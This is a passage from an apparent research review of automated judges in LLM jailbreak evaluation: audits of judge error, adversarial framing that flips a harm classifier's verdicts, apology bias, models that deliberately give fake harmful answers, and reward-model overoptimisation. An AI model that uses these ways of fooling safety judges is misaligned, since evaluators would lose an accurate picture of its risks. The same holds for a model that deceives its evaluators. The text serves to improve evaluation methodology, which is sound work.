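The trained classifier was right on 90% of the replies. It missed 7 harmful replies and wrongly accepted 52 others as harmful. The prompted judges mostly made the opposite error, missing harmful replies. The reported share of harmful replies would be 53% with the classifier as the reporting judge and 3% with the smallest Qwen model. Gao didn't tune the prompts for the three general-purpose models, all of which are small, so the wording may account for some of their misses.

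Accuracies of 90% and near 50% are compatible because they were measured on different sets of replies. Gao tested the judge on a mixed collection, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports results for replies that remained after StrongREJECT had removed those it classed as harmless. If Gao had scored HarmBench's classifier only on its 52 false acceptances and 52 of its 263 correct ones, the classifier's accuracy would have been 50%.

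Balancing doesn't explain the difference in precision, which is 83.5% in one study and about 22% in the other. The judges are different, and the StrongREJECT classifier is a much smaller model. The share of harmful replies also matters. If π is that share, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

HarmBench's classifier accepted 52 of the 326 harmless replies in Gao's set, so f is 16%. With π at 45%, the formula gives the 83.5% precision in the table. If only 5% of replies were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 24%. f would probably fall too, because most of the additional harmless replies would be refusals, which this classifier rarely accepts. Still, precision can drop a lot when most attacks fail, even if no attack exploits the judge's weaknesses.

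The audit by Schwinn and colleagues therefore shows that a high ASR can come largely from false acceptances, but not that sharing a judge between the attack and the evaluation caused them. The table from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* comes closer to showing this, because it covers a search that stopped once one judge accepted an output, and people then checked the results. But that search only resampled and never used the judge's scores to improve its prompts.

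### Uncertainty in the human verdicts

Human labels depend on what the labellers are asked to look for. The scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures compliance, so a target that confidently gave useless instructions could still receive the top score. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) uses a stricter scheme that sorts replies into five categories (rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful) and counts only the last as a success. Its manual analysis found that GPT-4-based judging methods overestimated the ASR by 27% on average. Part of that gap must come from the stricter definition, since HarmBench's criterion would count a reply that tries to help but gets the facts wrong as a success. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers marked 22% of accepted replies as harmful, and that share would probably be lower under the five-category scheme.

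*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that trained annotators, like automated judges, find replies to attacks harder to assess than replies to ordinary requests, especially when a reply is encoded or written as a story. Its own panel of judges, the best-balanced of the combinations its developers tried, flagged 37.9% of safe replies and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, even though it was tuned to avoid misses. The developers warn against taking the resulting rates as precise but still use them to compare systems, arguing that a fixed reference absorbs part of the error that systems have in common. However, a judge's error can differ widely between systems, as in the Best-of-N results, where one judge's false successes ranged from 1% for GPT-4o to 43% for the circuit-breaker model.

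The same judge can look good or bad depending on which replies people read. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 replies without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. The grader's five judgments had split on 341 of these replies, it had abstained on 197, and it had been unanimous on only 80. On the split replies, the grader agreed with the annotator no more often than chance. Its precision over the whole sample was 85%, but the annotator considered 80% of the sample harmful, so a grader that accepted everything would have had a precision of 80%.

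In that sample, the grader undercounted successful attacks. It accepted 402 replies, while the annotator counted 494 as successful, including 152 that the grader had not accepted. The annotator was fairly consistent, giving the same label to 93% of 124 replies on a second reading. An audit of only the accepted replies would have found the grader's 60 false acceptances but missed the 152 successful attacks it had not accepted.

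*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures both kinds of error on a more ordinary set of replies. Human labels on 600 examples agreed with a panel of three automated evaluators 89.0% of the time. The panel wrongly accepted 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of successful attacks. Together, these rates imply that about 96% of the replies it accepted were real successes. The panel missed a third of the successful attacks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. Its highest false-positive rate in any subject was 7.6%, for chemical threats.

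The leaderboard's researchers sampled 400 replies, about half accepted and half rejected by the panel, from the two targets with the most early successes, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the panel accepts fewer than half of all replies in normal use, the sample underrepresents its rejections, and the true miss rate is probably higher than 23.6%. For this panel and these targets, a published ASR based on one reply per behaviour would more likely be too low than too high.

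## Controlled tests of what moves a judge's verdict

Human audits show how often a judge is wrong but rarely why, because the audited replies differ in many ways at once. Controlled tests change one thing at a time. Some keep a reply's harmful content and change how it is presented, while others keep the harmful appearance and remove anything usable. If a judge's verdict depends on appearance, a search guided by that judge could learn to produce replies that only look harmful.

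### Agreement without content

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model past its safety training. Souly and colleagues call a jailbreak empty if the target model agrees to help but provides nothing an attacker could use. They had tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper's example broke off partway through what looked like bomb-making instructions. Most of the full replies that Souly and colleagues collected were vague or incoherent, and the ones they printed contained nothing usable about explosives.

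To see which judges gave credit for such replies, they applied 17 jailbreaks to 60 requests and four target models, including Dolphin, whose developers had tried to remove its safety training. Five paid labellers rated the replies, and the median rating served as the gold label for 1,361 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching against refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, a widely used GPT-4 prompt by 0.21, and the prompt that guides PAIR's search by 0.15. OpenAI's moderation service underrated them by 0.16. HarmBench's classifier and both versions of StrongREJECT were within 0.03 of the human average. Most of the jailbreaks were ready-made wordings, so a search that exploited these judges can't explain the errors.

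Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also make models less capable. They tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusals were unlikely. First they sent jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model that rarely refuses anything. Then they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers. The exam result is stronger evidence because the questions have an answer key, whereas StrongREJECT itself graded Dolphin's replies.

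If the judge mainly rewards willingness, a search can inflate its attack success rate (ASR) without finding any unusual flaw in the judge. The search will favour prompts that make the target more willing, and those prompts may also make the target's answers less useful.

StrongREJECT reduces this problem by scoring content as well as willingness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

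The refusal term is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Selection can still inflate the result. The best single jailbreak averaged about 0.74 on each of three targets, but taking the highest-scoring of the 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. Souly and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets remain highly vulnerable. Some of the rise must come from different jailbreaks working on different requests, but StrongREJECT scores were used both to pick the best jailbreak for each request and to calculate the average, so the optimiser's curse applies.

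The formula also leaves out accuracy. In the version of the instructions that Nguyen and colleagues reprint, the grader is told to comment on errors before scoring, but the scores cover only refusal, specificity and how convincing the reply is. A detailed, confident and completely wrong answer can therefore score 1.

### Answers with the facts replaced

Jailbroken models often give wrong answers. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, or content the model had made up, and proposed a set of examples for testing judges on such cases.

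Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested how judges grade answers containing falsehoods. They wrote 50 harmful questions and answers based on real criminal knowledge, then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the facts in the answers with falsehoods, leaving the menacing opening and closing unchanged. In one illustration, the ingredients of an explosive become table salt and water. Four language models then graded the results using five published judging prompts, with 100 question-and-answer pairs at each level of replacement.

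When none of the real knowledge was left in the answers, the judges still accepted 76% of them on average across the 20 combinations of prompt and model. Depending on the model, they accepted 98% to 100% with JailbreakBench's prompt, 0% to 60% with the strictest prompt, and 45% to 100% with the other three. Replacing up to three quarters of the facts lowered acceptance only slightly.

A low acceptance rate here doesn't prove that a judge recognises falsehoods, because a judge that rejects nearly everything would also have a low rate. The judges disagreed even about the answers whose facts were all intact. Calling the acceptances false positives also assumes that a judge should check facts, and some of these answers might properly pass under HarmBench's criterion.

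The models may not know enough to do better. In a separate test, the same four models marked statements about drugs, weapons and fraud as true or false. They were right 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluations lacked criteria specific to each request. Without such criteria, a judge can rely only on its own knowledge to recognize that a confident answer is wrong.

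Yan and colleagues conclude that feedback from judges must push attacks towards toxic wording and away from accurate content. That is plausible, but they didn't run an attack to test it. A search could also find accurate answers, since most of these judges accept them.

### Models that answer falsely on purpose

A target can also produce convincing falsehoods deliberately. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them harmless. Every output-only judge they tested mistook these answers for harmful ones.

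Papernotes, a website that summarizes research papers, describes one of the experiments, in which researchers told more than 80 models that they had to give up honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness, and gave an example of each choice. Many chose to give up honesty and fake an answer. Grok 3 rarely faked answers, but the closely related Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. More capable models weren't reliably more willing to lie (the correlation was 0.21, which could easily be chance).

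In another experiment, the researchers instructed models to fake harmful answers, removed any refusals, and gave the rest to eight judges, including HarmBench's classifier, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. The judges accepted more fakes from models with greater general capability. Llama Guard accepted the fewest, but only because it also misses a lot of real harm. So judges may accept more fakes as target models improve, even if those models become no more inclined to deceive.

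Few people can check whether a chemical procedure works, so the researchers also gave harmful themes to mathematics problems with known answers. They could then confirm that a model able to solve a problem was giving a wrong answer on purpose. They used these problems to validate a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations instead of its text. In three models of about 32 billion parameters, the probe flagged more than 99% of fake answers to harmful requests and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of ordinary replies, but it was unreliable on small models.

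They then gave Qwen3-32B a system prompt meant to make it give attackers false answers, and attacked it with a version of GCG. The attack produced replies that HarmBench's classifier counted as harmful, but the probe marked 96% of the outputs as fake. A published attack success rate for this target would have been badly wrong. However, the fakes came from the system prompt, so the result doesn't show that the search learned to exploit the classifier.

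These findings are consistent with StrongREJECT's good results elsewhere. Mu found that it matched human labels on 89.5% of one set of replies and 93.0% of another, second only to a newer evaluator called JADES. A judge can match human labels that often and still accept nearly every skilful fake if the test sets contain few of them, or if the human annotators couldn't recognise them either.

### Harmless framing around real harm

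The opposite error is to label a harmful reply harmless. Yang Gao took replies from the HarmBench set that human annotators and a judge had both labelled harmful, left the harmful text unchanged, and added harmless framing in four ways. Gao counted a verdict as flipped if at least one of the four changed it.

| Judge | Correct "harmful" verdicts | Flipped by at least one framing | Share of all 270 harmful replies still caught |
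|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 9 (3.4%) | 94% |
| Phi 3.5 mini, prompted | 175 | 100 (57%) | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 47 | 39 (83%) | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, prompted | 16 | 16 (100%) | 0% |

The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows what would remain if every harmful reply came with the framing that worked best against the judge. The prompted judges start from a low base because they missed many harmful replies even without framing. The 100% comes from only 16 replies, so the true rate could be as low as about 80%. Gao didn't test larger commercial models.

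Two annotators independently read a random sample of 80 flipped replies. They agreed on 75, and after Gao reviewed the other five, all 80 still counted as harmful. This was expected, since the harmful text hadn't changed. In two of the five disputed cases, the framing had also misled one of the annotators.

The trained classifier was far more stable, but only against framing that had not been optimised to fool it. When Gao used the classifier's own weights to search for changes to the framing, 21 of 30 confident correct verdicts flipped (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 86%), even though the harmful text again stayed the same.

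### Apologies in side-by-side comparisons

Models often apologise when they refuse, so apologetic wording usually accompanies a safe reply. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether 11 judges treat the wording itself as a sign of safety. The judges chose the safer of two replies, or called a tie, rather than labelling single replies.

In the first test, one reply was a copy of the other with an apology added, so the right answer was always a tie. In the second, which was closer to normal use, the two replies came from different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's replies and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The table gives both effects in percentage points for six of the judges. A positive number means the judge favoured the apology.

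| Judge | Near-identical replies | Replies from different models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The effect is much smaller when the replies really differ, because the verdict can then depend on those differences. A 15-point shift could still reverse a comparison between two similar models. In the second test, swapping the order of the replies had an even larger effect on some judges, up to 29 points, while making a reply longer without changing its meaning had almost no effect.

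Larger judges agreed with human annotators more often, but they weren't consistently harder to sway. If most safe replies in a validation set contain apologies, a judge that responds only to the apology will score well. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was less sensitive than most single judges but still reacted to apologies and order.

### Attackers and defenders select opposite errors

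An attack guided by a judge benefits from the judge's false positives. False negatives matter when a developer tries several defences and keeps the one with the lowest ASR, because this can favour a model that still gives harmful answers but phrases them in a way the judge fails to recognise. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raises both possibilities and notes that a model may look robust only because its style of reply makes the judge miss harmful answers.

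The size of each effect depends on the target. If a is the share of final replies that are harmful, raising the judge's false-positive rate by some amount adds (1 − a) times that amount to the reported ASR, and lowering its recall subtracts a times the loss. In this invented example, the judge starts with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%:

| Final replies that are harmful | Reported ASR | If an attack raises the false-positive rate to 40% | If a defence lowers recall to 45% |
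|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% | 38% |

Measured attack success rates are inflated most for strong targets and deflated most for weak ones. A strong target facing an attack tuned on the judge would have a measured rate of 50%, while a weak target with a defence tuned on the same judge would have one of 38%, so the safer model would look more dangerous. Extra tries can make up for the judge's random misses, but not for a style of reply that it misses every time.

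A target model that deliberately answers attackers with convincing nonsense may be safer than one that sometimes complies with harmful requests, but its reported attack success rate goes up because the judge counts the fake answers as successes. A developer who tunes on that rate would reject the defence.

### From a judge that can be moved to one that was

These experiments show which of a judge's errors a search could exploit, but not which ones a particular search has exploited. Yan and colleagues wrote their false answers themselves, and Gao added the framing after the targets had replied. The acceptance rate in a controlled test also doesn't show how much the errors inflate the ASR, because that depends on how often they occur in an attack's final replies. If 2% of those replies were fluent fakes, a judge that accepted every one would add at most two percentage points to the ASR, but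 if half were, it could add 50.

One kind of judge error doesn't explain another. The replies that the REINFORCE attack drew from the circuit-breaker model included stray letters and repeated words, which look nothing like fluent false instructions. To attribute the attack success rate to either weakness, someone would have to count replies of that kind in the attack's output and compare the count with that from a similar search on the same target that the judge didn't guide.

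## Experiments on optimising against a learned reward model

Finding out whether a search has exploited its judge requires comparing the judge's scores with the truth throughout the search. Red-teaming researchers have rarely done this, partly because it takes many human labels. Researchers who train language models have done it repeatedly with reward models, which judge quality instead of harm.

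A reward model takes a request and a reply and returns a numerical score. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which a person saw two replies to the same request and picked the better one. If the replies score r₁ and r₂, the standard assumption is that the person picks the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train a language model to produce replies that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, the language model can raise its score by producing replies that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly, as well as by producing better ones.

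### Tracking the proxy and the gold score

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao and colleagues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models, which were smaller, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

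They then optimised a language model's replies against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy's score. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation.

On average, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Scores on single questions were much more erratic. For the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the reply with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top reply out of 100, again by proxy score, described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top reply out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest proxy and gold scores of the three.

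To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised distribution of replies has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Rank all possible replies by proxy score, and let u be the share that score below a given reply. Choosing the best of n makes that reply n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the natural logarithm of this factor over the chosen replies gives:

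KL_bon = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula assumes that no two replies tie. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats it as an upper bound, and a model that often repeats itself would move less far than the formula predicts.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues set d = √KL and the average score of the unoptimised model to zero. These curves then fitted the gold scores well:

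R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to zero, because its slope there is infinite.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. It returns to its starting value of zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out.

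For example, let α be 1 and β be 0.2. The last column assumes that the proxy score rises linearly with slope α.

| Replies drawn (n) | KL | d | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 3.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |

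The proxy overstates the gain by almost a third with 10 replies, and by a factor of two when the gold score peaks. So a score can be badly inflated well before more optimisation lowers the gold score. The decline after the peak is slow, because KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies. Real proxy scores were close to a straight line, but Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted them well.

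Gao and colleagues put the best-of-n formula through an unusually strict test. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the new gold scores followed the formula's curve.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. As proxy size increased, the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size and only β changed. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

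A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the proxy any faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for the 6-billion-parameter model as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

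The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It and the proxies all started from GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that a human would notice, and the measured gap would not include those errors. Gao and colleagues mention such correlated errors as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

### How much optimisation the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one, in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Here M is the number of comparisons the proxy has learned from, and K is the maximum KL distance the optimised model may move.

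Their argument treats optimisation as picking one reply from a large set whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The best of N such replies beats the average by about σ√(2 log N), so even a perfect choice improves very slowly as N grows. Each comparison carries information about only two replies, which means that M comparisons cover at most 2M. If a fraction p of all replies is relevant to a given request, then:

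gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm on the right, moving further from the original model can't raise the bound. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound. On this theory, ten times as many comparisons would let best-of-n benefit from between three and ten times as many replies.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √log M fit was slightly worse with noisy labels, at about 95% to 96%.

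A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy the data couldn't separate the two. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The number of requests also increased with the number of comparisons, from two requests and 600 comparisons in the smallest dataset to 1,000 requests and 300,000 comparisons in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from a greater variety of requests. Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences or train a language model against the proxies.

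The theory predicts that gold scores plateau but doesn't explain why they fall. Its ideal proxy gives each reply its expected true reward, given the comparisons, so expected proxy and gold scores stay equal however hard anyone optimises. A calibrated judge has the same property. Gold scores begin to decline only when a real proxy uses its data less well than this ideal.

Performance can also decline without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model on preference pairs by making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. As the models moved further from their starting point, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written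 ones usually rose and then fell. When the constraint on this movement was loose, the models often did best after training on a quarter of the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula and a quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted these results about equally well, so the results don't favour either formula. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The largest model trained with IPO, one of the methods, showed little or no decline. GPT-4 supplied the gold labels throughout, so its preferences could affect where the curves peak.

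### Several proxies instead of one

If each proxy makes different mistakes, a language model should be less able to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed. To combine the scores, they tried taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

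With best-of-n, using the lowest proxy score or penalising disagreement between proxies prevented any visible decline in the gold score up to n = 12,500. Averaging the proxy scores also worked with clean labels but failed with noisy ones, because one proxy's large overestimate can still raise the average. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or penalising disagreement reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold score.

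Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after measuring how independent the proxies were. They pretrained five versions of the same language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about replies that one of them had selected.

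Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to choose the best of n replies, then scored the chosen reply with three kinds of grader. The model that chose the reply gave the highest scores on average, followed by models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version, then models from a different pretrained version. Grading with a model that shared the selector's pretraining therefore missed part of the inflation in the selector's scores. The gap remained when the models were larger.

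Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately also worked better. On one summarisation task, replies chosen by a single reward model beat those of the unoptimised model 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining. The grader was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which could itself score replies too highly. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a prompted PaLM 2 model that hadn't seen those data, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made replies worse.

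All five reward models in an ensemble could still make the same mistake, and when they all reward it, neither averaging their scores nor taking the lowest one helps. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant model's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for general quality made summaries twice as long. Training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to leave out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid but the summaries less useful.

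A standard result on averages puts a limit on what more members can do. If each proxy's error has variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average over k proxies has error variance:

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With a correlation of 0.5, five proxies remove 40% of the variance, and adding more can never remove more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for optimised models. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the language model optimised against it converges on the model that is best according to the biased average. The same limit applies to the panels of judges used in red teaming, and Schwinn and colleagues' audit found that judges make many of the same mistakes.

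### Control models in molecule design

Chemists met a similar problem in drug design. A search program proposes molecules, and a classifier trained on past laboratory results estimates how likely each is to act on a chosen protein. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) asked whether such searches exploit the classifier. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe their experimental design and repeat it in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

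Renz and colleagues split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers of the same type. One guided the search, and the other two served only as controls. The first control was trained on the same half of the data as the guiding classifier but with a different random seed, and the second was trained on the other half. For three proteins and three search programs, the guiding classifier's score climbed while both control scores levelled off much lower or fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one model or one dataset, and suggested stopping it when the control scores stop rising.

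Langevin and colleagues pointed out that nobody had checked whether the classifiers agreed before the search began. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added chemical variants of those molecules, and found large disagreements between the classifiers on this set too. For one protein, the guiding classifier gave its top-rated molecules scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but the classifier trained on the other half of the data scored them below 0.2. A search that only found more molecules of this kind would produce a large gap between the two classifiers' scores without steering towards any new error.

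Langevin and colleagues then used ordinary molecules with the same guiding score to estimate the control scores to expect at each stage. The observed control scores stayed within the expected range. This is a lenient test, because the range was wide enough to hold 95% of individual molecules, and an average can shift a long way inside it. The researchers accept that the search may still have exploited some errors.

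Their other test is more convincing. They built two tasks in which the three classifiers agreed from the start, and the gap largely disappeared. But they also started the searches from molecules like those in the training data, which may explain some of the improvement.

Red-teaming studies need the same kind of baseline. If a held-out judge rejects many of an attack's successes, it should also grade an unguided attack's replies that the in-loop judge scored just as highly. If it rejects those equally often, guiding the attack with the in-loop judge hasn't made that judge's errors more common among high-scoring replies, although the attack success rate is still inflated.

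Even in the tasks where control scores kept up with the guiding score, one search program produced chains and repeated rings that chemists wouldn't want in a drug. All three classifiers used the same simplified description of each molecule, and none penalised such structures. The final test in this field is to make the molecule. According to *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023), molecules designed this way are often inactive in the laboratory, mostly because of overoptimised scores.

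### Translation metrics that choose and grade

Machine translation is a closer parallel, because researchers often use one automatic metric both to choose translations and to grade them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. In one experiment, they had a 7-billion-parameter model produce 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used a metric to choose one. The table compares the chosen translations with the model's default ones. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are trained models, while chrF only measures overlap with a reference translation.

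| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (no metric) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

Translations scored highest on the metric used to choose them. Choosing by COMET or BLEURT slightly lowered scores on the other, raised MetricX scores and sharply lowered chrF scores. These scores alone don't show whether the translations improved. People have generally preferred translations chosen this way to default ones, so some of the gain is probably real. chrF may also penalise good translations that use different words from the reference.

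Human ratings suggest that the gain was overstated. In a 2024 competition, a system that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings. Pombal and colleagues note that a COMET gain of more than one point would normally mean that people prefer the better system over 90% of the time. That relationship comes from systems that hadn't used COMET to choose their output, and it doesn't hold for those that have.

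Language models used as judges behaved similarly. When one of them, Prometheus 2, chose translations from Chinese to English, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

The usual remedy is to grade with a different metric. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the competition data by measuring how closely each metric agreed with humans when comparing the COMET-guided system with its rivals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET scored 0.828, two other trained metrics scored 0.822 and a third scored 0.820, so replacing COMET with any of them would have gained nothing. The metric least related to COMET, chrF, scored only 0.596. A substitute metric needs to be accurate as well as independent, and in this case the accurate ones were closely related to COMET.

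Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct COMET. They learned how COMET's score normally relates to those of several other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected, and then predicted what COMET's score should have been for the selected translations. The correction left the result over all pairs of systems at 0.828 and raised the result among the best systems from 0.678 to 0.685. Some other combinations of metrics did better, up to 0.866, but that figure is the best of many variants, all measured on the same data.

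### How far the results carry over to red teaming

The judge that guides the attack corresponds to the proxy, and a careful human audit corresponds to the gold score. If the same judge also counts successes, the resulting ASR corresponds to the proxy curve alone. In the illustration with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 60,000 replies has a higher proxy score than the best of 1,400 but a lower gold score, so someone who saw only proxy scores would rank the two searches the wrong way round. A ranking of attacks by shared-judge ASR could be wrong for the same reason.

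The curves don't transfer directly, partly because many attacks stop at the first reply that the judge accepts. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n replies, so a larger n favours more extreme replies. An attack that resends one prompt until the judge accepts a reply doesn't select more strongly as it runs longer. If the judge accepts a share q of the target's replies to that prompt, the distribution of accepted replies is at a KL distance of exactly log(1/q) from the distribution of all replies. That distance is 0.7 when the judge accepts half of the replies, and 6.9 when it accepts one in a thousand. Selection is therefore strongest for the behaviours that the target resists most, and a single ASR mixes them with easy ones.

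The number of truly harmful successes in such a search can level off but can't fall. The reported ASR can keep climbing after the search has found nearly all the real weaknesses, as in the earlier example of 100 behaviours. This inflation comes entirely from selecting on noise, and a researcher who looked for a decline in true harm would miss it.

An ASR is also a share of yes-or-no verdicts, so it can't exceed 100%. Reward scores have no such ceiling, and the gap between proxy and gold scores can keep growing. Once an ASR has reached 100%, as REPRO's did, further optimisation doesn't change the reported rate even if it changes the replies.

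Reinforcement learning changes the language model, but attacks usually change only the prompt, so the replies are still what the target would say to that prompt. This makes KL hard to interpret, because a small rewording that turns a refusal into an answer can shift the distribution of replies a long way without exploiting the judge's errors. Much of that shift may be the weakness that the attack was meant to find. The target also starts from refusal, so a search initially has more room to increase real harm than an optimiser has to improve the quality of a model that already tries to answer well.

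Of the attacks covered so far, the REINFORCE version of GCG is most like the reward-model experiments. It keeps raising a continuous score after the judge has accepted a reply, so the true harm of its replies could rise and then fall as the search continues. The flat human ratings in Schwinn and colleagues' audit, which covered only accepted replies, can't rule this out.

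## Ways to grade and report independently of the search

To measure the errors that a search has selected for, a researcher needs a grader that the search couldn't use, either a second automated judge or a person.

### A held-out judge

HarmBench uses one version of this design, with separate test and validation classifiers. Mazeika and colleagues prohibit using the test classifier to develop attacks or defences. They also reserve 100 behaviours for development and 410 for the final test, so that nobody tunes an attack on the behaviours used to score it.

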